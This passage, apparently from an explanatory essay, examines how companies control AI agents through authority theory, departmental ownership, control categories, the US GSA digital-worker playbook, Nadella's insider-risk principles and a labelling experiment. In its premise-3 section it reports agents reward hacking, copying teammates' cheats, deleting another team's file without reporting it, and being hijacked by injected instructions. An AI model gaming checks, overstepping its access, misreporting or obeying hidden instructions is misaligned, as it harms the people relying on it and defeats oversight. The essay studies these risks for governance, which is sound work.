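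A manager with dozens of agents, or one very busy agent, may have the final say on every decision but little control over what is decided. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A company's board, for example, has formal authority over its top executives, but they may dominate the board in practice because they know more about the business.

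In their model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, her expected gain is

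E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B,

where B is the value to her of her preferred project. The symbol α is a number above 0 and up to 1, and measures how well the two parties' interests agree. It is the share of B that she can expect when the subordinate's favourite project goes ahead. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e.

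Suppose the finance manager must approve every invoice above €5,000, and the agent sends her each one with a recommendation. She investigates one case in ten herself, and the agent has enough information for a sound recommendation in 95% of cases. The manager's name is on every approval, but the agent has effectively decided 85.5% of the cases (0.9 × 0.95) and she has decided 10%. In the other 4.5%, neither has enough information, and in the model nothing goes ahead.

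A manager who values her time correctly will check a better agent less, so the agent gains real authority without any change to its mandate. If she investigates slightly more often, her expected gain rises at a rate of B × (1 − αe), where e is the probability that the agent has the information. If α is 0.98, the agent's recommendations nearly always suit the company. The rate is then about 0.41B when the agent has the information 60% of the time and about 0.07B when the agent has it 95% of the time, so checking the better agent is worth roughly a sixth as much.

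The calculation assumes she knows α. She can estimate it for a new agent only by investigating cases herself, and once she stops checking, she can no longer tell whether the estimate still holds. If an update makes the agent worse at spotting false bank details, she may keep approving its recommendations because last year's were good.

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions under which subordinates gain real authority while their superior keeps the formal right to decide. The superior may have too many subordinates to follow what each is doing, too little time before a decision is due, or a reputation for leaving small matters alone. Several superiors may also have to agree before any of them can intervene. An organisation that puts one person in charge of many agents working around the clock creates the first two conditions at once.

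Some of the theory doesn't apply well to software. The subordinates in the model favour projects that advance their careers or save them effort, and one of the main reasons for giving them formal authority is that people work harder to find things out when nobody can overrule them. An agent has no career to advance, and a company is unlikely to get better work from it by giving up the right to overrule it. That removes much of the case for giving an agent formal authority. The point about information still applies, because it doesn't depend on motives. An agent may recommend the wrong payment because of a badly worded instruction or a missing record, and a manager who knows nothing else about the invoice will approve it.

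Real authority can shift to an agent that has no right to decide anything. Wells Fargo, an American bank, has deployed AI customer service agents across more than 4,000 branches, and PYMNTS reports that they cut the time to find information from ten minutes to 30 seconds. A banker who uses the time saved to read the original policy still controls the answer to the customer, but the agent largely determines that answer if the banker simply repeats what it found.

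A manager who wants to keep real authority needs information that didn't come through the agent. Rereading the agent's summary of an invoice helps little, because it contains only what the agent selected. Opening the purchase order or phoning the supplier helps more, but she can do that for only a small share of cases.

### Which department owns the agents

In the example company, the finance department decides what the invoice agent may pay. The IT department controls the agent's access and installs model updates. The purchasing department maintains the orders that the agent checks invoices against, and the personnel department has to find new roles for the clerks. If an update causes the agent to refer twice as many invoices to people, IT staff can show that the software is running properly. Finance staff can reply that nobody warned them about the update, and purchasing staff may discover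 that their own untidy orders caused most of the referrals. Each department can explain part of the problem, but none is clearly responsible for solving it.

*The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, November 2025), a study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG, argues that companies must manage an agent as both a tool and a worker. According to Wladawsky-Berger's blog summary of the study, this puts departments in conflict. IT managers want predictable systems with clear specifications, while personnel directors want ways to supervise and appraise whatever does the work. Finance directors need to know what return to expect and over how many years to write off the cost. The business departments want the agent to be efficient and to adapt when circumstances change.

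Even budgeting for an agent can cause disagreement. Companies usually pay for a machine at the outset and write down its value on a schedule, whereas an employee is a continuing expense who becomes more valuable with experience. An agent needs money for development at the start and more later to keep it useful. Deloitte's consultants similarly observe that agents "act like workers but are funded like technology", and add that this can leave it unclear who decides what the agent may do, who bears the risk and who answers for the quality of its work. BCG and Deloitte both sell help with such problems and so have a reason to emphasise them, but the different demands they describe are ones that each department already makes of staff or software.

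Ransbotham and colleagues recommend that IT, personnel, finance and operations govern agents jointly under one framework. But Aghion and Tirole's analysis suggests that a subordinate gains real authority when several superiors must all agree before they intervene, because any one of them can block a correction. In the example company, a committee of four departments might take three weeks to agree on a lower payment limit, while the agent went on paying under the old one. The departments could avoid this by writing the rules together but allowing any one of them to suspend the agent alone. A false alarm would then delay some payments, but this usually costs less than three weeks of wrong payments.

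### Whether the operating model needs a redesign

Deloitte argues that a company that adds agents but keeps jobs, approvals and departments designed for people will gain little from them and may make existing faults worse. Ransbotham and colleagues also argue that traditional management frameworks will no longer work. Yet surveys suggest that many companies have adopted agents, or plan to, without much reorganisation.

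| Survey | Respondents | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, November 2025, as reported by Wladawsky-Berger | Executives around the world | 76% see agents as more like a coworker than a tool |
| Microsoft, 2025, as reported by PYMNTS | 31,000 employees in 31 countries | 46% of leaders say their companies use agents to automate work processes fully; 28% of managers plan to hire someone to manage teams of people and agents |
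| Deloitte, 2026 | Companies using or planning to use AI | 84% have not redesigned jobs to fit AI; fewer than half are changing how they recruit and develop staff |

Microsoft sells agents, and the other two surveys come wholly or partly from firms that sell advice about them. The surveys also measure different things. An executive can think of an agent as a coworker, or even put it on the organisation chart, without changing anyone's duties. Deloitte's 84% is the most direct evidence that companies have left jobs unchanged, but it doesn't show that those companies did worse than the rest.

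A study of more than 700 software firms found that after they introduced coding agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review). The rate at which they completed features and other planned tasks did not change by a statistically significant amount. These figures come from Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes an account by the technology site Ars Technica.

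The extra work had built up at the review stage. The average time between submitting a change and merging it rose by 49%, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back for revision nearly doubled. Firms responded in part by increasing the share of workers who reviewed code by 14%. By March 2026, 80% of the firms also used AI for some reviewing, but it wrote less than a quarter of the review comments. Newer models may now do more of the reviewing.

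These results support part of the case for redesign. The firms sped up one step but left the next dependent on people, so work queued between the two and the gain was lost. Sumner organised the successful Bun translation differently, with two reviewing agents for every one that wrote code and an automatic test suite to check the result. But the software firms may not have been able to do the same. The new version of Bun was correct if it behaved like the old one, and the tests could check most of that. A firm building a new feature has no old version to compare it with, and somebody must still judge whether the feature is what customers wanted.

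A complete redesign also carries risks. Ransbotham and colleagues acknowledge that fitting agents into existing processes brings quicker returns, while rebuilding the processes takes longer and commits more resources in the hope of a larger gain. A company may also reorganise around the weaknesses of this year's agents and find that next year's have different ones. The evidence better supports a smaller change, which is to find the step where work piles up and redesign it before adding more agents.

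GovTech, the Singapore public body that builds digital government services, took roughly this approach when it introduced coding agents. Rajah & Tann report that it began with its own employees and low-risk systems, and did not let the agents connect to external tools. During this phase it set up central logging and monitoring, tested the system against attacks, and worked out how to connect approved tools safely. It also used what it learned to reduce the mental effort of approvals for staff. The example company could begin the same way, with matched stationery invoices under €500. If most referrals came from badly written purchase orders, the company would need to change how its purchasing department worked before raising the agent's limit.

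## The argument for treating agents as neither people nor systems

The example company already knows how to control a clerk and how to control a payment program. Its invoice agent does a clerk's work but is itself a piece of software. Dong (2026), in *When Execution Is No Longer Human*, argues that neither set of controls is enough. A manager can ask whether an employee had the right to act, or whether a program followed its specification, but Dong considers neither question sufficient for an agent. The argument for a separate category has four premises:

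1. Agents use discretion, so an organisation cannot control them only by specifying and testing their behaviour in advance.
2. Nobody can punish an agent, and it has no legal standing, so controls built for employees do not bind it.
3. Agents have traits that neither employees nor conventional software share. Exact copies of an agent repeat the same error, its behaviour changes when somebody replaces its model, and it may follow instructions hidden in what it reads.
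4. Organisations attach controls to categories, so an agent in the wrong category gets the wrong controls.

The conclusion is that organisations should give agents a category of their own. Premises 1 and 2 do not establish this on their own, because a company could test an agent like software and also supervise it like a clerk. Premise 3 has to show that the two sets of controls would be incomplete even when used together.

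### Premise 1: agents use discretion

Discretion is the freedom to choose among actions that the rules leave open. The invoice agent uses it when it judges whether "site works, phase 2" on an invoice means the same as "groundworks, rear car park" on the purchase order.

Testing gives the company some assurance about such judgements. Suppose it tries the agent on 3,000 past invoices and finds no errors. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. At 400 invoices a day, a rate of 0.1% would still produce a wrong decision every two and a half days. The estimate also holds only for invoices like those in the test, and a fraudster will try to send one that is different. A tester can read the line of a fixed script that compares the amount with €5,000 and know how the script will treat every amount, but nobody can read a language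 model to learn how it will treat every description of building work.

An experiment by the start-up Andon Labs produced some mistakes of this kind. According to Duet's World Economic Forum article, *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, the company put one agent in charge of a café in Stockholm and another in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The agents handled prices, stock and hiring. The café's agent ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed. Ordering supplies is part of a café manager's job, so a list of permitted actions would not have prevented the mistake. However, Andon Labs had left the agents' goals loose to see what they would do without human oversight. A weekly budget for each type of ingredient might have prevented much of the waste.

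Trading algorithms are a problem for this premise. Investment firms have long let programs decide what to buy, when and at what price, faster than any person could approve the orders. The firms classify these programs as systems and test them in advance, but they also cap the size of orders, monitor results as they come in and keep a way to stop all trading at once. These precautions confirm that testing is not enough for a program with discretion, but they also show that such a program can still be a system.

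The invoice agent's discretion is harder to contain than a trading algorithm's, because it covers more than numbers. A trading algorithm can do only a few things, and caps on price, quantity and total exposure apply to every order it could place. Its losses are also financial and usually show up quickly. A €5,000 cap addresses only one of the things the invoice agent could get wrong. The payment system cannot distinguish €2,000 for repairs that a builder carried out from €2,000 for repairs that never happened. But this is a difference of degree. An agent that could only move money between two of the company's own accounts, up to a daily limit, would be no harder to contain than a trading algorithm.

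### Premise 2: nobody can punish an agent

Duet says that agents lack the legal accountability, moral responsibility and reputational incentives of regular employees. A clerk who pays a friend's false invoice knows beforehand that they risk dismissal and prosecution. If an agent pays a false invoice, the company can switch it off, rewrite its instructions or replace its model, but these are repairs rather than penalties. No one can sue the agent, and it has no savings or career to lose.

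The premise is too broad, because much of the control over employees does not depend on punishment. A payment system that rejects anything above €5,000 restricts a clerk and an agent equally well. Having someone else create the purchase order also helps in both cases. The controls that fail with agents are those that give an employee a reason to behave, such as a disciplinary code or a signed promise to follow the anti-fraud policy. An agent can readily write such a promise, but the company would gain nothing from it.

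Organisations manage to deal with companies, which have no conscience either. A cleaning firm cannot feel shame or go to prison, yet its customers control it through contracts, inspections and the threat of withholding payment. On this view, an agent's lack of a conscience should not prevent organisations from controlling it.

The comparison with a cleaning firm shows that control can work without a conscience, but the firm has money to lose and is run by people who care about losing it. If a customer withholds €10,000, the firm's director has a reason to send better cleaners. The invoice agent has no such person inside it, so a sanction has to fall on someone outside it, such as its vendor or the manager who set its limits. Although an agent can supply an explanation, only a person or an organisation can therefore be accountable, in Bovens's sense, for what it did.

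Dong uses "architectural power" to describe the ability to shape an agent's behaviour by writing its instructions, choosing its tools and deciding when it must ask for approval. The people with this power may not be the most senior. In the example company, an IT employee could change how the agent treats hundreds of invoices a week by adding one sentence telling it to ignore small differences in quantity. The company can train, supervise and discipline that employee in the usual ways. Dong also recommends that the same group should not always control an agent's instructions, tools, memory, evaluation and final approval, which applies segregation of duties to the people who configure the agent.

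### Premise 3: agents combine traits that are usually separate

None of the traits in premise 3 is unique to agents. A payment script can also run as a thousand identical copies, a new clerk behaves differently from the last one, and fraudsters trick people with false letters. If the premise is true, it is because agents combine all these traits with discretion.

A second copy of an agent is a much weaker check than a second clerk, because exact copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a new supplier's invoices have a confusing layout, and each of four clerks has a 5% chance of mistaking the deposit for the full price. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four make this one is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. Four copies of the invoice agent share one model and one set of instructions, so a layout that misleads one will probably mislead the others, and the chance that all four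 make the mistake is much closer to 5%. The gap remains large in practice, though it narrows because a model's output can vary from run to run and clerks who learned from the same supervisor may share a misunderstanding.

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments involved 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count as acceptable, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

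Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, as 34% of agents still cheated after seeing an example that an AI reviewer had rejected. The habit also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. People learn tricks from their colleagues too, and these figures do not show that agents do so more readily. But they suggest that a company should remove a bad example from its agents' shared records, as well as marking it as wrong.

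**Replacement of the model.** The best evidence that an agent's behaviour depends on its model comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security firm Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces such cheating to training, which reinforces whatever scores well on measures such as passing a test, so a model may learn to score highly without doing what its developers wanted.

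In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

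| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The scores do not predict how often an agent would cheat in an accounts office, because they depend on the scenarios that Gray Swan chose. They are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores means little. But that much imprecision cannot explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

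If the example company replaced its agent's model with one from further down the table, the mandate, permissions and instructions would stay the same, but the agent might behave very differently. The two Gemini 4 models came out six days apart, and one cheated more than twice as often as the other. Replacing a model can also improve an agent's behaviour, as the two versions of Claude Opus suggest.

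Change control already covers new versions of software, but a new model needs more testing than an ordinary update. The developer of an ordinary program can usually list what an update changes, so testers can concentrate on those parts. Nobody can produce a comparable list for a new model, so the company has to test the agent's judgement again from the beginning, much as it would put a new clerk on probation. Those tests can still miss problems. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses an automated monitor to look for cheating and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

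Gray Swan also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 (East Money) reports in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) that across 15 attacks, the chance of hijacking was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test but only in the middle on cheating, so a company cannot judge a model by one score.

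Fraudsters also deceive clerks, often with a letter announcing new bank details, but a clerk knows that a supplier's letter is not an order from the finance manager. An agent's model receives both its instructions and the supplier's invoice as text, and may confuse the two. An attacker may also be able to rent the same model and try hundreds of versions of a false invoice until one works, which nobody can do with a particular clerk. If the company runs 50 copies of the agent, an invoice that deceives one will probably deceive most of the others. This is the best case for premise 3 because the danger comes from the combination. A payment script doesn't follow instructions in an invoice, and 50 clerks would not all react to it in the same way.

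### Five kinds of worker compared

| | Discretion | Sanction | Exact copies | Legal standing | Main means of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Wide, within a role | Discipline, dismissal, prosecution | No | A person in law | Training, supervision, spending limits, appraisal |
| Contractor | Wide, within a contract | Withheld payment, damages, lost business | No | A person or company in law | Contract terms, inspection, insurance |
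| Payment script | None beyond its written rules | None; only people around it can face one | Yes | None | Specification, testing, change control |
| Trading algorithm | Wide over price, timing and quantity, but over few kinds of action | None; only people around it can face one | Yes | None | Testing, order limits, live monitoring, a stop switch |
| Invoice agent | Interprets documents and chooses steps, within a mandate | None; only people around it can face one | Yes, though their output can vary | None | Mandate, permissions, approval points, monitoring, new tests when the model changes |

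The invoice agent resembles the payment script in its legal standing and in whether it can be sanctioned or copied. It is closer to the clerk only in its discretion. A company that had to classify the agent as either a person or a system should therefore treat it as a system. The case for a third category depends on how much goes wrong when companies treat such agents as systems.

### Premise 4: controls follow categories

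When a clerk joins the example company, the personnel department routinely issues a contract and a job description and assigns a manager. New software routinely gets a security test and an entry in the IT inventory. If the company registers the invoice agent as software, the agent will get both, but no routine will prompt anyone to write down what it is authorised to do or check a sample of its decisions.

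Belapure's *The Employee Without a Name* describes three companies whose staff call their agents a "rerouting tool", "the bot" and "the system". The rerouting tool, at a logistics company, makes 340 freight-routing decisions a day without a person approving each one. Belapure complains that such agents have the authority of employees while companies govern them "like software licenses". The article doesn't name the companies or show that governing agents this way harmed any of them. The US government's experience is better evidence, because federal agencies have wrongly classified software both as people and as systems.

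### "Digital workers" in the US government

*Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (Vought, 2019), a May 2019 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, applies the word "identity" to people, devices, automated technologies and "non-person entities". Agencies must manage the digital identities of automated tools, including AI, so that they are "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed". They must also be able to issue, update, revoke and destroy the tools' credentials. This requirement does not mention a human sponsor.

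The duties of sponsors come from the *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), which the General Services Administration wrote with a subcommittee of federal security officers and last revised in December 2022. The playbook defines a digital worker as automated software that does a business task much as a human user would, and that uses AI or other means to make decisions by itself. The category is narrower than "non-person entity", which also includes organisations, hardware and ordinary applications.

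According to GSA, agencies most often tried to fit digital workers into the procedures for human staff. Some records required details that made no sense for software, such as the location of its workstation, and had no field for the person who looked after it. Other agencies ran digital workers on accounts meant for systems or groups, which made them harder to distinguish from other software. These administrative failures are modest, but they are the kind premise 4 predicts.

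GSA's solution gives each digital worker two people:

| | Sponsor | Custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Who may serve | A federal employee | A federal employee or contractor |
| Responsible for | The digital worker's compliance | Its daily operation |
| Main duties | Appoint the custodian and a backup; answer questions from government leaders; oversee who has access to the digital worker | Complete training; change passwords; maintain access; oversee any retraining of the model; monitor what goes in and comes out |

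The custodian must also have access comparable to the digital worker's. The sponsor and custodian formally acknowledge their responsibility at the start and again every year, or every six months if an error could have severe or catastrophic effects. In those cases, GSA suggests a sponsor as senior as the chief information officer. It also asks agencies to document why they need the digital worker, to give it only the access it needs, and to check that its role does not breach the segregation of duties. An agency may decide that a low-risk digital worker needs no identity, and therefore no sponsor.

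The 2019 requirement remains in force. *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum of 31 August 2026, tells agencies to follow the earlier policy when they manage digital identities, and replaces only its provision on shared services for identifying members of the public. The sponsor's and custodian's duties never had the same force, because GSA states that its playbook is neither official policy nor mandated action. A federal agency must therefore be able to tell its automated tools apart and audit them, but it need not appoint sponsors for them.

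PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified way to establish the identity of AI agents across agencies. Agencies may still have followed the 2019 memorandum, which requires consistency only within each agency.

The precedent shows that an organisation can create a separate category for software that does a person's work, and can assign named people to it. But GSA wrote its playbook before agents built on language models were common. GSA expects its checks to confirm that a digital worker "will only act as programmed". A company cannot expect that of the invoice agent, because nobody programs each of its steps. An identity helps establish which agent made a payment, but not whether the agent had authority to make it.

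### Risk tiers as an alternative

A sceptic could accept all this and still see no need for a third category. The company could keep classifying agents as systems, sort all systems into risk tiers and apply stricter controls to the higher tiers. The scoring scheme in GSA's playbook shows what such tiers can do.

The scheme adds up points for six factors. The invoice agent would get 10 for running unattended, 5 for using operational data, 10 for connecting to both internal and external networks, 25 for affecting outside organisations, 10 for having a standard account and 10 for acting on its own conclusions without review. Its total of 70 would put it in the "high" tier (56 to 90), which requires a sponsor, a custodian and a code review after every code change.

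A fixed payment script would not count as a digital worker. If the company still scored a script with the same access as the agent, the script would lose only the 10 points for acting on its own conclusions, and its total of 60 would put it in the same tier as the agent. If supplier records included sensitive personal data, both scores would rise by 50 and both programs would be "critical".

The tiers work as intended, because a script with a faulty rule could do as much damage as an agent. But they measure only how much harm a program could do, and the company also needs to know how that harm might happen. Reviewing every code change is a sensible precaution for the script, but the agent's behaviour could change because a vendor replaced its model, with no change to the company's code. The agent also needs protection against instructions hidden in invoices, which the script doesn't follow.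 A single set of controls for the tier would therefore be too weak for the agent or excessive for the script.

The company could respond by adding a class of "systems that use discretion", with its own controls. This would meet the objection, but the new class would be the proposed category under another name. Keeping it among systems has some advantages, since agents would stay in the IT inventory and under change control. But people may assume the standard software controls are sufficient and forget the additional ones. Having the additional controls written down matters more than whether the company lists agents among its systems or beside them.

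A new category can also be too broad. GSA counts chatbots among the common types of digital worker, although a chatbot that answers questions about office opening hours needs little of what the invoice agent needs. The example company would do better to define its category by delegated authority. The category would then include an agent that can send emails itself, but not one that only drafts them for a person to send.

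### Three meanings of "category"

People who argue that agents need their own category may be making any of three claims:

- **A category for controls** determines which records, limits, tests and reviews apply to an agent.
- **A category of organisational member** gives an agent a place among the staff, with a role, a manager and perhaps a line on the organisation chart.
- **A category of legal person** would let an agent own property, make contracts and be a party to a lawsuit.

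Being listed in a register, being a legal person and being a member of staff do not imply one another. A company may keep a register of its vans, with inspection dates and a named keeper for each, without treating them as staff. Its suppliers may be legal persons without belonging to its staff.

Describing agents in the terms used for staff makes it easy to start treating them as staff. Some federal identity systems require a first and last name, so GSA suggests using the group's function as the first name and "DW" with a number as the last. An imaginary hospital program in GSA's playbook appears in the directory as "Diagnosis DW01". The name makes the program easier to audit but doesn't make it a member of staff. Duet describes agents as "organizational actors", and Belapure asks what framework would surround a person who held an agent's job. The answers include performance reviews and succession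 planning. A company can write down an agent's limits and preserve what the agent has learned about suppliers without treating it as an employee. Performance reviews are less useful, unless they just mean testing, because the agent has no stake in the result.

The four premises justify, at most, a separate category for the purpose of controls. Discretion and copying affect which controls work, but have no bearing on who belongs to the organisation. Nobody can punish an agent, which counts against membership because staff normally have to answer for their conduct. An agent's lack of legal standing is not a reason to give it any, since the law can hold the people and companies behind it liable. Dong keeps the claim similarly narrow, treating current agents as systems that people design, deploy and govern.

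Confusing these claims can weaken controls. Suppose the example company lists the invoice agent on its organisation chart as an "accounts assistant". A year later, an employee reads a rule that two members of the finance staff must approve each new supplier, and counts the agent as one of them. A new supplier then needs only one human approval, and if the supplier turns out to be fake, the company has only one person to question.

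## Tool or employee: two rival views and an experiment

Some organisations without a separate category for agents call them tools, and others call them employees or teammates. People who defend either word usually do so because of their views on management. In January 2026, four researchers tested whether the choice of word changes how carefully managers check the work.

### The agent as a tool

On the tool view, responsibility stays clear only if the agent is somebody's instrument. When a clerk gets a total wrong because of a bad spreadsheet formula, people blame the clerk, not the spreadsheet. Matthew Kropp of the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the consultancy BCG, told Fortune (2026) that AI is "just a piece of software" that nobody can hire or fire, so a person has to be responsible. Emma Wiles, a professor at Boston University, warns in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling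 your AI agent an employee* that people who called their spreadsheet Steve might eventually believe Steve had made the mistake.

*Who Produces?*, a paper on AI and managers, gives a reason for this, arguing that AI takes over production without taking on a matching share of accountability. A manager who delegates invoices to a clerk shares accountability with the clerk. If she delegates them to an agent, people remain fully accountable even though they do less of the work, and calling the agent a tool reminds them of that.

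The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also prefers to call AI a powerful tool rather than a teammate, because designers of tools aim to keep trained users in control. But *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) points out that organisations that adopt this approach assume the tool is reliable, and so create no routines to make up for its mistakes. The invoice agent needs such routines because it will sometimes misread invoices.

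A tool also normally has a user, but when the invoice agent pays a supplier at two in the morning, nobody is using it the way a clerk uses a spreadsheet. Each department that helped to set it up can say that the tool was somebody else's. The tool view makes a person responsible without identifying who that is.

### The agent as an employee

The employee view is that agents use judgement, which no specification fully covers. Companies had this problem with clerks long before they had it with agents. They give a clerk a role, which explains the purpose of the job and so helps the clerk with cases the rules don't cover. During onboarding, colleagues pass on things that nobody wrote down, such as which builder always bills the deposit separately. At a performance review, a manager considers whether the clerk's decisions were good. On this view, only these methods are adequate for managing something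 that uses judgement.

HelixML's *Modelling the AI-Augmented Organisation* (2026), a post from an AI software vendor, recommends extending the organisation chart to "colleagues that happen not to be human", with a person accountable at the top. The usual alternative, picturing agents as a swarm, doesn't show who reports to whom. *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026) describes charts that could also record system access and spending authority. For the invoice agent, such a chart might show the €5,000 limit.

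Some companies already work this way. A logistics executive told Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, about an agent with a job description, a clear role and performance targets, "just like anyone else". The researchers also invented an agent called Heath Ledger, which matches a finance department's invoices to orders and chases missing documents. It has a job title and monthly performance reviews, but a manager must sign off every payment, so it has less authority than the invoice agent, which has no title.

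An agent has no stake in a performance review, but a monthly review would still help if the finance manager read 50 of the agent's decisions and had its instructions corrected. She could do this whether she called the agent an employee or a tool, so the two views disagree mainly about the effect of the word "employee". Supporters of the employee view expect the word to prompt the reviews and coaching that software rarely gets, while supporters of the tool view expect it to make people feel less responsible.

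### The agent as a powerful insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered a third comparison in October 2026 when he proposed that companies treat advanced AI models as insider risks, a security term for the danger from people who already have legitimate access to a company's systems. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reason, which is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker. He does not assume the models are malicious. Companies already manage powerful insiders by establishing their identity, limiting their privileges, logging what they do and setting boundaries for them.

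The insider comparison borrows only the staff controls that work regardless of a person's motives. A rule that a treasurer needs a second signature to move €1 million applies whether she is honest, careless or the victim of a stolen password. Nadella wants the equivalent controls for AI to be outside the model. In the original post, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), he traces this to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

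Nadella listed seven principles, including that no model should check its own work, that every meaningful action should leave a readable record that nobody can alter, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. He accepted that models can test one another but warned that a company may end up with "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model watches another. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that he repeated the comparison in Sydney in November.

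Microsoft sells agents and the software that controls them, so Nadella has a commercial interest in this advice, but auditors have given largely the same advice about people for decades. It is better at limiting the damage an agent can do than at catching poor judgement within those limits. An agent could pay for repairs that never happened without breaking any limit or leaving any fault in the log. The company therefore still depends on people reviewing the agent's work carefully enough to notice.

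### An experiment with three labels

Wiles and three researchers from the BCG Henderson Institute (Megan Hsu, Julie Bedard and Kropp) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives who worked in personnel or finance. About 85% were in the United States. Of those surveyed, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation or work charts.

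The 23% probably overstates how many organisations treat agents as staff, because the question covered work charts, and an agent can appear in a diagram of a process without being listed among the employees. Many organisations also describe AI as both a tool and a teammate. Among managers whose organisations list agents, 76% said their organisation presents AI as a tool and 51% said it presents AI as a teammate.

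About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Personnel managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budgets. Within each field everyone saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three accounts of where they came from:

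- **AI tool:** the manager had drafted them with an AI tool that she had recently started using.
- **AI employee:** ALEX-3, an AI employee, had drafted them. It had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
- **Human employee:** Alex, a person, had drafted them, and had also reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the chart.

The first two accounts differ in more than a label, because in one the manager herself used something new and in the other a subordinate of six months did the work. If managers checked ALEX-3's drafts less carefully, the cause could be its six months in the position or the idea that someone else had written them, rather than the word "employee". The comparison between ALEX-3 and Alex is cleaner because both had held the same position for the same time.

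The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Recall is the share of the errors that the manager caught, and precision is the share of her flags that marked real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags ten passages, seven of which are actual errors. Her recall is 0.35, her precision 0.7 and her F1 about 0.47. Flagging everything would raise her recall to 1 but greatly lower her precision.

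Managers could also ask for someone else to review the documents. When asking carried no penalty, nearly all of them did. The researchers therefore attached a bet to a second version of the question. A manager who asked for another review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more. Because the possible gain and loss were equal, asking made sense only for a manager who thought she had probably missed most of the errors. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the leadership, the AI system and anyone else.

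### The results

Across all 813 managers, calling the author an AI employee rather than an AI tool had no statistically significant average effect on any of the main outcomes. Average accuracy was 0.48 with the tool label and differed by less than 0.01 with the employee label.

The effects appeared among managers whose organisations already list agents on their charts. The table gives the averages for the tool label in that subgroup, and adds the estimated effect of each of the other labels to them:

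| Managers whose organisations list agents | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Asked for another review when it carried a risk | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% | About 0% |

The AI-employee label lowered accuracy by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, raised requests for another review by 22 points and shifted about 9 points of accountability away from the manager. The human label, if anything, had the opposite effect on all three, so managers did not become less careful simply because a subordinate had done the work.

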